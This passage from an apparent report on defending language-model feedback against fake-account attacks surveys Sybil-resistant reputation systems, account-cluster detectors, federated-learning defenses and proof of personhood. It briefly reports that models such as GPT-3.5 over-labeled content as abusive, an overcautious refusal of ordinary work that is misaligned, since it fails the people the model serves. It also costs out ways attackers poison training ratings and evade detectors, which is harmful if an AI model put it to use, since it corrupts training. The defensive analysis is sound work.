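Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted computers essential because, without them, a malicious group that gave high ratings only to its own members could keep any trust it received. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network designers' own computers, and leave better selection methods to later research.

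In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that some such head start is unavoidable. In computer scientist Jonathan Traupman's summary, a reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks if swapping the accounts' labels leaves the scores unchanged. An attacker could use fake accounts to copy the entire honest network, including who rated whom, and a rule that uses only the pattern of ratings would have to score the copy like the original. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) notes that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain rules that treat accounts differently can resist the attack. On Tournesol, an attacker can copy the pattern of vouches but not the who.int addresses.

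A head start alone doesn't make a system safe. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, point out that fake accounts can multiply an attacker's reputation in EigenTrust by up to 1 ÷ a, which is large when a is small. The corresponding value in Solidago is 0.2, which gives a factor of 5 (1 for the attacker's own trust plus the 4 in the guarantee). Solidago therefore improves on EigenTrust mainly by capping the trust that gets multiplied.

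Tran and colleagues also explain why a good reputation system can be a bad voting system. Some reputation systems prevent fake accounts from raising the attacker's own reputation, but give each fake account a reputation almost as high. The attacker can then vote with hundreds of them. A voting system has to limit the combined weight of the fake accounts, and Solidago guarantees such a limit.

### Votes that travel through friends

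Tran and colleagues' alternative, SumUp, limits votes directly. It uses a trusted vote collector and a network of links between people who know each other. Every vote must reach the collector through these links, and most links can carry only one vote on a given item. If an attacker persuades three honest people to form links with fake accounts, the attacker can get about three votes through on that item, however many fake accounts there are.

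The few links next to the collector couldn't carry all the honest votes, so SumUp gives those links more capacity, based on how many people are voting. This works because few users vote on any one item. In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected over 90% of honest votes. In the voting records of the news site Digg, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious, and a manual check of a sample suggested that at least half had strong signs of a Sybil attack.

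SumUp's limit holds only with high probability, because an attacker who happens to have a link close to the collector can get more votes through. Solidago's guarantee has no such exception and is slightly stricter in this example. Three fully trusted users who each vouch for one fake account, and for nobody else, give the attacker a total trust of at most 3 × 0.133 × 5 = 2.

Both systems depend on links being hard to get. Tran and colleagues assume they are, because links reflect friendships outside the website. That assumption looks weaker now that an attacker can use a language model to write friendly messages asking hundreds of trusted users for vouches. The attacker could also pay for vouches. In SumUp, a link that keeps carrying bad votes loses capacity, but Solidago's trust formula doesn't penalize vouching for a fake account. Other systems use friendship links to detect fake accounts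 rather than to limit their votes.

### Earning weight through accuracy

Tournesol's trust score does not depend on how well a person judges videos. Another approach is to give more weight to people whose ratings turn out to be right. This also removes the need for a list of trusted institutions.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method for sites that recommend things such as films. Suppose a site predicts that you will give a film three stars, and another user's rating raises the prediction to four. If you later give the film five stars, that user made the prediction better and earns credit. If you give it one star, the user loses credit. The method then limits each user's influence so that

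largest possible damage on the next item ≤ credit earned so far + c ÷ n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the site should withstand, and c is the maximum total damage allowed. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account can do only 0.001 damage. It can do more after helping with other predictions, but its net damage never exceeds 0.001, so 1,000 such accounts can do a net damage of at most 1. This holds even if honest users are a minority.

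This protection also limits honest newcomers, whose first ratings hardly count. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest user grows at most in proportion to log(n ÷ c). Preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would therefore roughly double the loss. They also proved that any system with the same protection must sometimes lose about this much, because it can't tell a well-informed newcomer from a random guesser until both have rated many items. So no useful system of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

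Because the method limits net damage over all items, the kettle manufacturer's fake accounts could earn credit with accurate ratings of recipes and travel tips, then use it all to distort the ratings of kettles. The manufacturer would get the ratings it wanted with no net damage to the site by the method's own measure. Separate credit for each subject would prevent this, but honest users would then start with almost no credit in every subject. Resnick and Sami also measure only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, so an attacker might do further damage by distorting later predictions.

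### Weighting people who label answers

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their labelers look at pairs of answers and report how likely the first is to be the better one. The company combines the reports by weight, trains the model, and later sees which answers its customers preferred. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1. After each round,

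new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they didn't. The constant α depends on the number of labelers and rounds.

Because the error is squared, labelers minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. If a labeler believes that the first answer has a 70% chance of being preferred, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% to gain influence gives 0.30. With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If each labeler's error equaled its expected value in every round, the honest labeler would finish with a weight of 0.079 and the exaggerator with 0.026.

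Hao and Duan proved that the system's average error approaches that of the best labeler as the number of rounds grows. Taking the plain average or median of the reports does not achieve this. They tested the method with randomly generated preferences, so it is unclear how well it would work with real people.

Using this rule unchanged on ordinary users would be dangerous. Weights can only fall, which does no harm in a fixed group of labelers because only relative weights matter. But on a website with open sign-up, a new fake account with a weight of 1 would count almost 13 times as much as the honest labeler with 100 rounds of experience. A company would have to give newcomers a weight near the bottom of the range, as Resnick and Sami do.

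### Accuracy about taste

A rating on a matter of taste can be accurate only as a prediction of what someone else will like. Resnick and Sami's method can assess that accuracy for a single user, so a person with unusual taste gets recommendations shaped by different raters.

A company that trains one model for everyone has to choose whose preferences it should follow. Hao and Duan weight labelers by how well their feedback matches customers' later preferences. If 70% of customers prefer short answers, a labeler who reports preferring long ones will lose voting weight, while one who correctly predicts what customers want will keep more of it. The method therefore favors good forecasters, who may not be the people whose opinions the company wants to learn. It also depends on honest customers, because fake ones could change the outcomes used to judge labelers' accuracy.

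*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. But the guarantee applies to users deciding whether to deal with one another, so each group can make different choices. A single chatbot that either recommends a product to everyone or doesn't cannot satisfy two groups that disagree about it.

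Solidago gives an expert and a beginner the same trust if both have an email address at a trusted domain. That seems reasonable for deciding which videos deserve a wider audience, because there is no later outcome to check the answers against. Hoang and colleagues would like to take certified expertise into account, which would require someone to decide who the experts are.

### How well Solidago has been tested

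Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos, with 100 runs. Dishonest users rated videos against honest users' general preferences. The scores correlated more strongly with the videos' true quality as the share of honest users rose. With strict limits on each user's influence, the correlation stayed positive, apparently even when most users were dishonest. Looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were honest.

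In the simulation, everyone with starting trust was honest, so it did not test what happens when an attacker gets a trusted email address. It also had only 30 users, too few to show how the system handles thousands of fake accounts.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have guarantees only for separate steps, not for the system as a whole. One possible weak point is the step that puts everyone's scores on a common scale. Tournesol bases the scale on the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1. A user can reach that score with a single vouch from a fully trusted user who has vouched for no more than three people. An attacker with one such vouch and a lot of automated activity could therefore help set the scale for everyone else, although the system limits each user's influence on this step too.

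By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos, an average of roughly 19 comparisons per user. Community Notes has collected hundreds of times as many ratings. Tournesol shows that the method can run on a public website, but an attacker has much less to gain there than from manipulating a major chatbot. Hoang and colleagues suggest that Tournesol's data could also help train language models, which would make the site a more attractive target.

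### Who chooses the trusted institutions

Cheng and Friedman's result means that somebody has to choose a starting point for trust, and no formula can make that choice neutral. Tournesol's list of trusted email domains favors people whose employer or university runs its own email system and checks who gets an address. A self-employed plumber with a Gmail account depends on other users vouching for them or on the voting weight that Tournesol allows unknown users.

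A user has a trust score above zero only if a chain of vouches leads back to someone with a trusted address. After three steps with one vouch each, the score is 0.0024, so it would take over 400 such users to equal one user with a trusted address. This loss of trust at each step limits the influence of honest communities far from the trusted institutions as well as that of fake accounts.

Hoang and colleagues suspect that Tournesol's contributors are far from representative. They suggest giving more weight to users from underrepresented groups, but warn that attackers would then claim to belong to those groups.

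Tournesol also relies on the institutions' own checks, a kind of dependence that Douceur warned about. A dishonest administrator at a trusted university could create 50 addresses in an afternoon, and under the guarantee they would count as 50 people, each able to hand out a trust of up to 4.

An AI company could use the same formulas for user feedback. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 honest users in the kettle example have trusted accounts, and they gave 50 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down. The trusted total is −100, and everyone else shares an allowance of 22. The manufacturer can't bring the total above −78, however many free accounts it opens. To reach zero, it also needs 71 trusted accounts, which would cost $1,420 at the $20 assumed earlier for a credential that is hard to get in bulk.

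If the company also let users vouch for one another, 15 trusted accounts could be enough, at a cost of $300 plus the price of the fake accounts they vouch for. A company would probably do better without vouching, because it makes the attack cheaper and chatbot users have little reason to vouch for strangers.

This protection also greatly reduces the weight of honest users. Without vouches, the 1,800 honest users who lack trusted accounts have a combined weight of 22, even when there is no attack, so the company loses 89% of the weight of its honest feedback. It could reduce the loss by giving starting trust to more kinds of account, but the manufacturer would then buy whichever kind was cheapest.

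## Finding groups of fake accounts by behavior: Facebook and Anthropic

If an AI company could find the fake accounts, it could discount only those, instead of discounting every stranger as Tournesol does. A single fake account can look like a real customer, but an attacker has to run many with limited time, money and equipment. Social networks have tried to detect these groups by their friendships and, more successfully, by their behavior.

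### Friendship networks

SybilGuard and its successors treat a social network as a map of accounts joined by friendships. According to Mohaisen and Kim, these methods make two assumptions. The first is that honest users are so well connected that a random walk, which starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a random friend, could end almost anywhere among them after 10 to 15 steps, even in a network of millions. The second is that fake accounts have few friendships with real people, however many they have with one another. Under these assumptions, a short random walk from an honest account will rarely reach a fake one.

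In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking called SybilRank. It first gives trust to a few accounts known to be real. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. SybilRank stops this process early, then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher just for having more friends. The accounts at the bottom are probably fake.

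Suppose the friend lists of all honest users have a million entries, and 1,000 of those entries are fake accounts. About 0.1% of the trust then crosses to the fake accounts at each step, or about 1% in ten steps. If the fake accounts' own lists make up 10% of all entries, those accounts would eventually hold 10% of the trust. The process has to stop before then, because the ranking would no longer separate fake accounts from honest users.

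SybilRank worked well at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Tuenti employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank placed lowest, about 90% were fake.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) casts doubt on the method's assumptions. The study examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, and found that most were not friends with any other fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fake accounts, which had 134,941 friendships with each other and 9.8 million with real users. Attackers had used photos of attractive young people and sent requests to popular users, who were more likely to accept strangers.

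Cao and colleagues reply that SybilRank works even if fake accounts aren't friends with one another, as long as they have few friendships with real users. But the accounts in Renren's largest group averaged 155 friendships with real users. *Íntegro* (2015) also warns that attackers can befriend many real users with simple tricks.

Renren's fake accounts differed from real ones in how they made friends. People accepted only 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of a normal user's. Yang's team combined this rate with the number of requests sent and whether an account's friends knew one another. Their simple rule caught 98.7% of the fake accounts in a test and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) used similar evidence to judge new Facebook accounts that had sent only a few requests. Given one fake and one real account,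 their method rated the fake one as more suspicious over 90% of the time.

A chatbot company can't use any of this directly. Its customers talk to the model rather than to one another, so they have no friend lists and send no friend requests. To get a network, Tournesol had to ask its users to vouch for one another.

### SynchroTrap

Facebook also used SynchroTrap, a method that doesn't rely on friendships between accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how it finds accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time. Attackers often can't avoid this pattern, because they run many accounts from a few machines and their customers order a certain number of likes by a certain date.

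SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object. The object can be something the attacker wants to promote, such as a Facebook page, or something the attacker's accounts have to share, such as an internet address. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

matched actions ÷ (actions by the first + actions by the second − matched actions)

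If two accounts each liked ten pages in a week and eight of those likes match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8) = 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Two ordinary users with ten likes each, whose only match was liking the same film's page within an hour of each other, would have a similarity of 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05.

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret. Accounts joined by a chain of links form a group, even if those at opposite ends never acted together. Facebook kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, because almost all the accounts in them turned out to be malicious.

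Checking every pair among a million users would take about 500 billion comparisons. SynchroTrap avoids most of them by comparing only users who acted on the same object. It does this daily and adds up the results each week.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of the accounts and confirmed that over 99% were malicious. Facebook's other defenses had missed most of them. But nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed, and many of those it caught were not fake. In a sample from campaigns promoting Facebook apps, only 29% of the accounts were fake. Most of the rest belonged to real people, and attackers had taken them over using malware or tricks.

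Facebook therefore sent the accounts bot checks instead of simply closing them. It canceled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, so that the owner of a hijacked account kept any genuine likes. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught at least twice, some because the attacker or the real owner had passed the check.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading actions over more time or more objects. Cao and colleagues proved that SynchroTrap limits the number of accounts that can act on one object undetected, but the limit is too high to matter. For a week divided into one-hour windows, their formula allows more than 10^49 accounts. In practice, deadlines and a shortage of machines limit attackers instead.

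Facebook later added a classifier that judges an account partly by the accounts connected to it. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains that an attacker can control how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many requests all of its friends send. The classifier uses more than 20,000 such measurements. Facebook trained it first on a large number of rough labels produced by simple rules, then on a smaller number of careful human judgments. Facebook estimated that the classifier reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other defenses had achieved.

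### Linking accounts that rate a chatbot

An AI company could link accounts by what they have in common instead of by friendship. Each kind of link also connects some honest people, and an attacker can avoid most kinds with extra money or effort.

| What accounts share | Honest people who share it | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Families, small businesses | Use free accounts or buy more cards |
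| Device | Families, library visitors | Use separate or simulated devices |
| Network address | Offices, universities | Route traffic through many addresses |
| Nearly identical prompts | Students with the same homework | Have a language model reword them |
| Time of ratings | People reacting to the news | Spread the ratings over weeks |
| Direction of ratings | People with the same opinion | Mix in other ratings |

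Network addresses are weak evidence by themselves. Facebook found single addresses that more than 100,000 people used in one day, and the two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million addresses. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence, but free accounts don't need a card.

SynchroTrap's formula would need some changes, because two customers rarely rate the same answer. The company would first have to group answers by subject, such as recommendations of a certain kettle. If two fake accounts gave ten ratings each and eight matched, their similarity would again be 0.67. But if each account gave only one thumbs up to an answer recommending the kettle and nine to unrelated answers, their similarity would fall to 0.05, the same as for two strangers who liked one film.

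A strict per-user cap therefore makes groups harder to find. The kettle manufacturer has to use 200 accounts instead of 20, but each account has to do only one suspicious thing. A campaign with 200 accounts would also fall below Facebook's minimum group size. Lowering the minimum would catch smaller campaigns, but also more groups of friends, classmates and colleagues.

### FoolsGold

The direction in which ratings push a model is the hardest thing for an attacker to disguise, because the ratings have to push it toward the attacker's goal. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) uses direction to protect federated learning, in which each participant sends a server changes to a shared model, as phones did for Gboard. In one experiment, ten honest participants, each with examples of only one digit, trained a model to read handwritten digits. Two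 fake participants labeled 1s as 7s, and the finished model read 96% of 1s as 7s.

Their defense, FoolsGold, adds up each participant's changes over time and measures how closely the totals point in the same direction. The measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A participant's starting weight is

1 − highest similarity to any other participant

FoolsGold gives two fake participants with a similarity of 0.98 a starting weight of 0.02 each. An honest participant whose highest similarity to anyone else is 0.2 starts with 0.8. FoolsGold then scales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes the rest toward 0 or 1, which leaves the fake participants with no weight and the honest one with full weight. Another step reduces the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a fake one.

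FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake participants when there were only 10 honest ones. Multi-Krum, an earlier defense that removes unusual changes, works only if at most about a third of participants are fake. FoolsGold detects similar accounts more easily when there are more of them.

FoolsGold failed against a single attacker because it looks for participants who resemble each other. An AI company without a per-user cap would have this problem, because one account could submit all 200 ratings. Fake participants can also hide their similarity by adding random changes that cancel out when the server combines their updates, but FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parts of the model that matter for its answers. A more careful attacker can measure the similarity between the fake participants and send malicious changes only when it is low. At one very cautious setting, this required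 at least ten fake participants for every honest one opposing them, instead of just over one. An attacker with enough fake accounts can still succeed, but has to buy many more of them.

Honest agreement is a bigger problem for user feedback. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold still worked when honest participants had similar data, because random variation made their changes differ. But it wrongly penalized an honest participant in another test, and none of the tests involved opinions. The cycling club's 5,000 members are real people, but their ratings would all push the model in the same direction, so FoolsGold could give them almost no weight.

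The method would also take a lot of computation and storage. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold compares every pair of participants and has to store their models. A company with millions of customers could compare only accounts that rated the same subject, as SynchroTrap compares only accounts that acted on the same object.

### 24,000 accounts at Anthropic

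In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the companies allegedly wanted for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

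| Company | Exchanges | Evidence described by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, details in the requests that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Details in the requests that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Details in the requests, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

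Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, received supporting evidence from other companies. It says it is highly confident in naming the three companies, but it has published too little of its data for outsiders to check this.

Some of the fake accounts came from businesses that resell access to Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The 200 accounts in the earlier feedback budget would be less than 1% of this reseller's accounts.

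The accounts were meant to collect answers, not to rate them. The resellers spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and outside cloud services, so it is unclear how many of the accounts could have rated answers in the consumer chatbot. The case shows that someone can keep thousands of fake accounts open at a leading AI company, but not that anyone has used them to poison feedback.

A feedback campaign would also be much harder to notice. The fraudulent accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and Anthropic describes receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. The manufacturer needs only 200 counted ratings and could spread them over a month of ordinary conversations about subjects such as recipes and taxes.

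### When most flagged accounts are real

Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so the chance that a flagged account is fake is

9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 19,800) = 31%

The detector is right about 98% of honest accounts, but these outnumber fake ones by 99 to 1, so more than two thirds of the accounts it flags are honest. The share of flagged accounts that are fake, called precision, depends heavily on how common fake accounts are and how often the detector flags an honest one by mistake.

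| Fake accounts per million | Fake accounts caught | Real accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 2% | 70% |

The row with 98.7% uses the error rates of Renren's detector. The detector's precision was far higher in its own test because half of the 2,000 test accounts were fake. The last row uses Facebook's estimate, cited by Xu and colleagues, that 5% of its monthly active users were abusive accounts. The first row is closest to a small feedback campaign, in which nearly every flagged account would be real.

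SynchroTrap could reach 99% precision because it required a whole group of accounts to act alike repeatedly, but even that may not be good enough for automatic bans. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, point out that on a platform with billions of users, a detector with 99% precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people every day. They recommend responses that do little harm when the detector is wrong, such as asking for a phone number, which lets a real person get back in.

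Lowering the contributor weight of suspicious accounts does even less harm. If the company in the example banned every flagged account, 19,800 people would lose access to the chatbot. If it instead gave their feedback a weight of 0.1, they could keep using the chatbot, and honest users would lose only 1.8% of their total weight, while the fake accounts would lose 81%. At $1.93 per account and rating, as in the earlier budget, an attacker who needed the weight of 200 full ratings would need about 1,050 accounts, costing about $2,030. If the company ignored flagged feedback completely, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, costing $3,860, and honest users would lose 2% of their weight.

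Lower weights also keep attackers from easily telling which accounts the company has caught. For the same reason, honest users who are wrongly caught can't appeal. Some honest users may also be affected more than others, since people who share an office network or a strong opinion are more likely to look like a group of fake accounts. A company could check whether its filter removes much more feedback in some languages or countries than in others.

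Bans still make sense when the evidence is strong, for example when hundreds of accounts were paid for with the same card. A ban forces the attacker to buy replacements and, if the company requires a minimum account age, to wait until they are old enough.

### Language models and detection

Language models weaken some of these methods more than others, because attackers can use them to disguise an account's prompts and conversations but not a payment card it shares with other accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described still used highly repetitive prompts, so at least the attackers who were caught hadn't disguised their work, despite having access to good models.

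Companies can use language models to examine suspicious accounts more closely. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) survey the use of these models against online abuse. They conclude that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use cheaper methods first and save the large model for difficult cases. Large models can also label training examples and summarize evidence for human reviewers.

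In the base-rate example, a language model would have to read the conversations of 28,800 flagged accounts instead of a million. Suppose it recognized 80% of the fake accounts among them and misclassified 5% of the real ones as fake. Then 7,200 fake accounts and 990 real ones would still be flagged, raising precision from 31% to 88%. But the company would catch only 72% of the fake accounts instead of 90%.

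These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the model doesn't repeat the first detector's mistakes. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models such as GPT-3.5 labeled too much content as abusive, apparently because their safety training had made them overcautious. Their survey mostly covers harmful content rather than fake accounts, and a fake account's conversation about kettles may contain nothing harmful. The model would need to see the whole group's ratings, payment details and timing, because one conversation wouldn't show that the same person was behind the others.

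## Proof of personhood: World ID

A company that relies on detection has to guess which accounts belong to the same attacker. With proof of personhood, each person gets one credential, and a service can check that no two of its accounts use the same one. World ID is the best-known attempt to offer this to anyone in the world. People get a World ID by letting a machine called the Orb scan their irises. The project behind it, World (formerly Worldcoin), was until recently best known for giving its own cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project.

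### From an eye scan to a code

According to the *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, enrollment starts with an app that creates a random secret number and keeps it on the phone. The person then visits an Orb, a device that photographs the face and eyes. Software on the Orb checks that the camera is facing a living human and not a photo or a screen. It then turns the pictures of the eyes into an iris code, a mathematical description of the iris pattern.

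World must next check whether the iris is new, ideally without keeping a database of irises. It splits the iris code into random-looking pieces and spreads them over computers run by separate organizations, including universities. Together, the computers can tell whether the iris matches one from an earlier enrollment. The Orb encrypts the photographs and the iris code, sends them to the person's phone, and deletes its own copies. If the iris is new, World adds a scrambled version of the phone's secret number to a public list.

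When a service asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the phone holds the secret number behind one of the entries on the list, but not which entry. The phone also sends a code called a nullifier. In the original design, described in Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, it amounts to

code = hash(secret number, public value for the service)

A hash always turns the same input into the same output, but nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. Here are invented codes for two people:

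| Person | Code at a chatbot | Code at a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4f2c | 9b07 |
| Ben | d831 | 16ae |

If Ana tries to open a second chatbot account, her phone produces 4f2c again, and the chatbot's operator can refuse the account. If the operators of the chatbot and the forum compare their lists, they find no code in common and nothing to connect 4f2c with 9b07. They could still recognize her if she gave both the same email address, and Tools for Humanity acknowledges that its codes don't prevent this.

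World ID 4.0 came out in April 2026. It ties the credential to an account instead of one device, so people can replace their keys, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains. A replacement key has to produce the same codes as the original, or the owner could register everywhere a second time.

A service can also ask for a separate code for each action. An AI company could define "rate an answer for the next training run" as an action and count only one rating per person for that run. It could store the code with the rating instead of a user ID, which would suit Anthropic, since it removes user IDs from feedback.

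### Credentials without an eye scan

Irises are only one possible basis for such a system. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential and that people be able to use a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to link those pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together.

A government could meet both requirements by offering everyone with a tax number a credential whose use can't be traced. Most national digital IDs don't qualify. Estonia's, for example, shows which citizen is acting. The proposal assumes that AI can't appear in person or break strong cryptography. World's newer Selfie Check is therefore a weaker credential for this purpose, because it doesn't require a visit to an Orb.

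Adler and colleagues would like there to be several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But if five issuers each gave everyone a credential and an AI company accepted them all, one person could open five accounts. An attacker who needed 200 accounts would then have to recruit only 40 people.

It is unclear how many users would accept proof of personhood. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people, who were skeptical of a new technology with unknown risks. Their willingness to use it depended on which data they had to provide, whether a government or a company issued the credential, and what it was for. They cared more about security in areas such as finance and health. Some suggested credentials that expire, repeated biometric checks, and government supervision of issuers. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they would scan their eyes to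 rate a chatbot's response, but many would probably refuse.

### Who uses World ID

World had verified about 13 million people by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and more than 18 million by July 2026, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. About 21 million more had joined World without an Orb scan. Growth may have slowed, because the company had already reported 17.9 million verified people in April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million were in North America, roughly 0.3% of the population of the United States and Canada.

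The dating app Tinder uses World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile. In October 2026, Zoom made World ID available to business customers who worry about deepfakes on video calls. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World will put Orbs in its clients' offices to enroll their staff. World announced tools for banks at the same time but named no bank as a customer.

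No AI provider is publicly known to require proof of personhood before it counts feedback. That includes OpenAI, despite Altman's roles there and at World. The closest plan comes from the identity company Okta, which wants to let software providers limit how much each verified human can use their services and protect free tiers from abuse, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There*. An AI company could limit ratings in the same way.

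### Buying somebody else's credential

An attacker who can't fake an iris can still pay a real person for a World ID. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World replied that people were selling verified World IDs, not iris scans. A spokesperson told The Block that people had taken money to enroll at an Orb and have the credential delivered to somebody else's app. World had detected several hundred such cases, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*.

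In April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for a much lower price, 50 cents, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that their owners had been to an Orb. Neither figure is as reliable as the Cambridge index of phone-code prices.

Still, the two prices give a range. The table uses the earlier budget for 200 counted ratings, in which the attacker loses half the accounts to detection, but replaces the phone code with a credential.

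| What each account needs | One rating per account | Ten ratings per account |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code, 29 cents | $772 | $120 |
| World ID at 50 cents | $856 | $129 |
| World ID at $30 | $12,656 | $1,309 |

If an eye scan cost the attacker 50 cents, it would offer hardly any more protection than a text message. At $30, it would make the attack about 16 times as expensive under the stricter cap. The attacker would also have to find 400 sellers, about as many as the cases World said it had detected in 2023.

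World has since made credentials harder to sell. Its Face Auth feature compares a new selfie with the signed photographs from the Orb, so a buyer can't pass the check with their own face. If a service asked for a selfie every month, the buyer would need the seller's help each time. A seller could also take the money and then take back the credential, since World said in 2023 that people could reclaim one by visiting an Orb again.

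World ID would also make bans more effective, because a banned person who signed up again would produce the same code, and the company could refuse it. To get back in, the attacker would have to find a new person instead of just getting a new phone number.

However, low enrollment could undo much of this in the kettle example. If the 2,000 honest users had enrolled at the North American rate, only about six could rate answers. Their total would shrink from −1,000 to about −3, and the manufacturer could cancel it with three credentials. At $30 per credential plus $100 for preparation, the attack would cost about $190, less than the $210 when the company only capped ratings at ten per account. A company could avoid this by giving unverified users' ratings a reduced weight instead of none.

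### A verified person with an AI agent

Like the identity checks in surveys, World ID shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show who wrote the rating, which could come from the holder's AI agent. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World is developing ways for agents to prove that they act for a verified human.

The per-user cap would still work, because an agent acting for one person would get only that person's allowance. But if 10,000 people, none of them attackers, let the same assistant rate answers for them, the company would receive 10,000 ratings that came from verified humans' accounts but mostly reflected one model's preferences.

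### Asking people to prove it again

Another approach is to keep checking for a human after an account is opened. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes giving every account a new task in each period, such as a day, with a few seconds to complete it. An account that fails is inactive for that period. Each answer works for only one account, so an attacker can't reuse it for others.

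They prove a limit on the number of active accounts:

accounts ≤ people available × tasks one person can solve per period

The attacker's cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and the attacker must pay it again in every period. A one-time eye scan does not impose this recurring cost.

A cost that grows in proportion to the number of accounts can still be low. If each account has to complete one ten-second task a day, one hired worker can keep 200 accounts active in 33 minutes a day. At the earlier figure of 5 cents for ten seconds of work, this costs $300 a month. The 2,000 honest users would together spend ten times as long on the tasks as the attacker's worker. A monthly Face Auth check is harder for the attacker because it needs the right person for each account, whereas any worker can match two pictures.

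The proof also assumes that machines rarely succeed before the deadline. Maleki and colleagues tested this with 30 people and a set of publicly available AI models:

| Task | People succeeded | Models succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted picture | 92%, in 6 seconds | 12%, in 18 seconds |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85%, in 12 seconds | 18%, in 22 seconds |
| Respond with voice or movement, such as reading a phrase aloud | 100%, in 8 seconds | About 0% |
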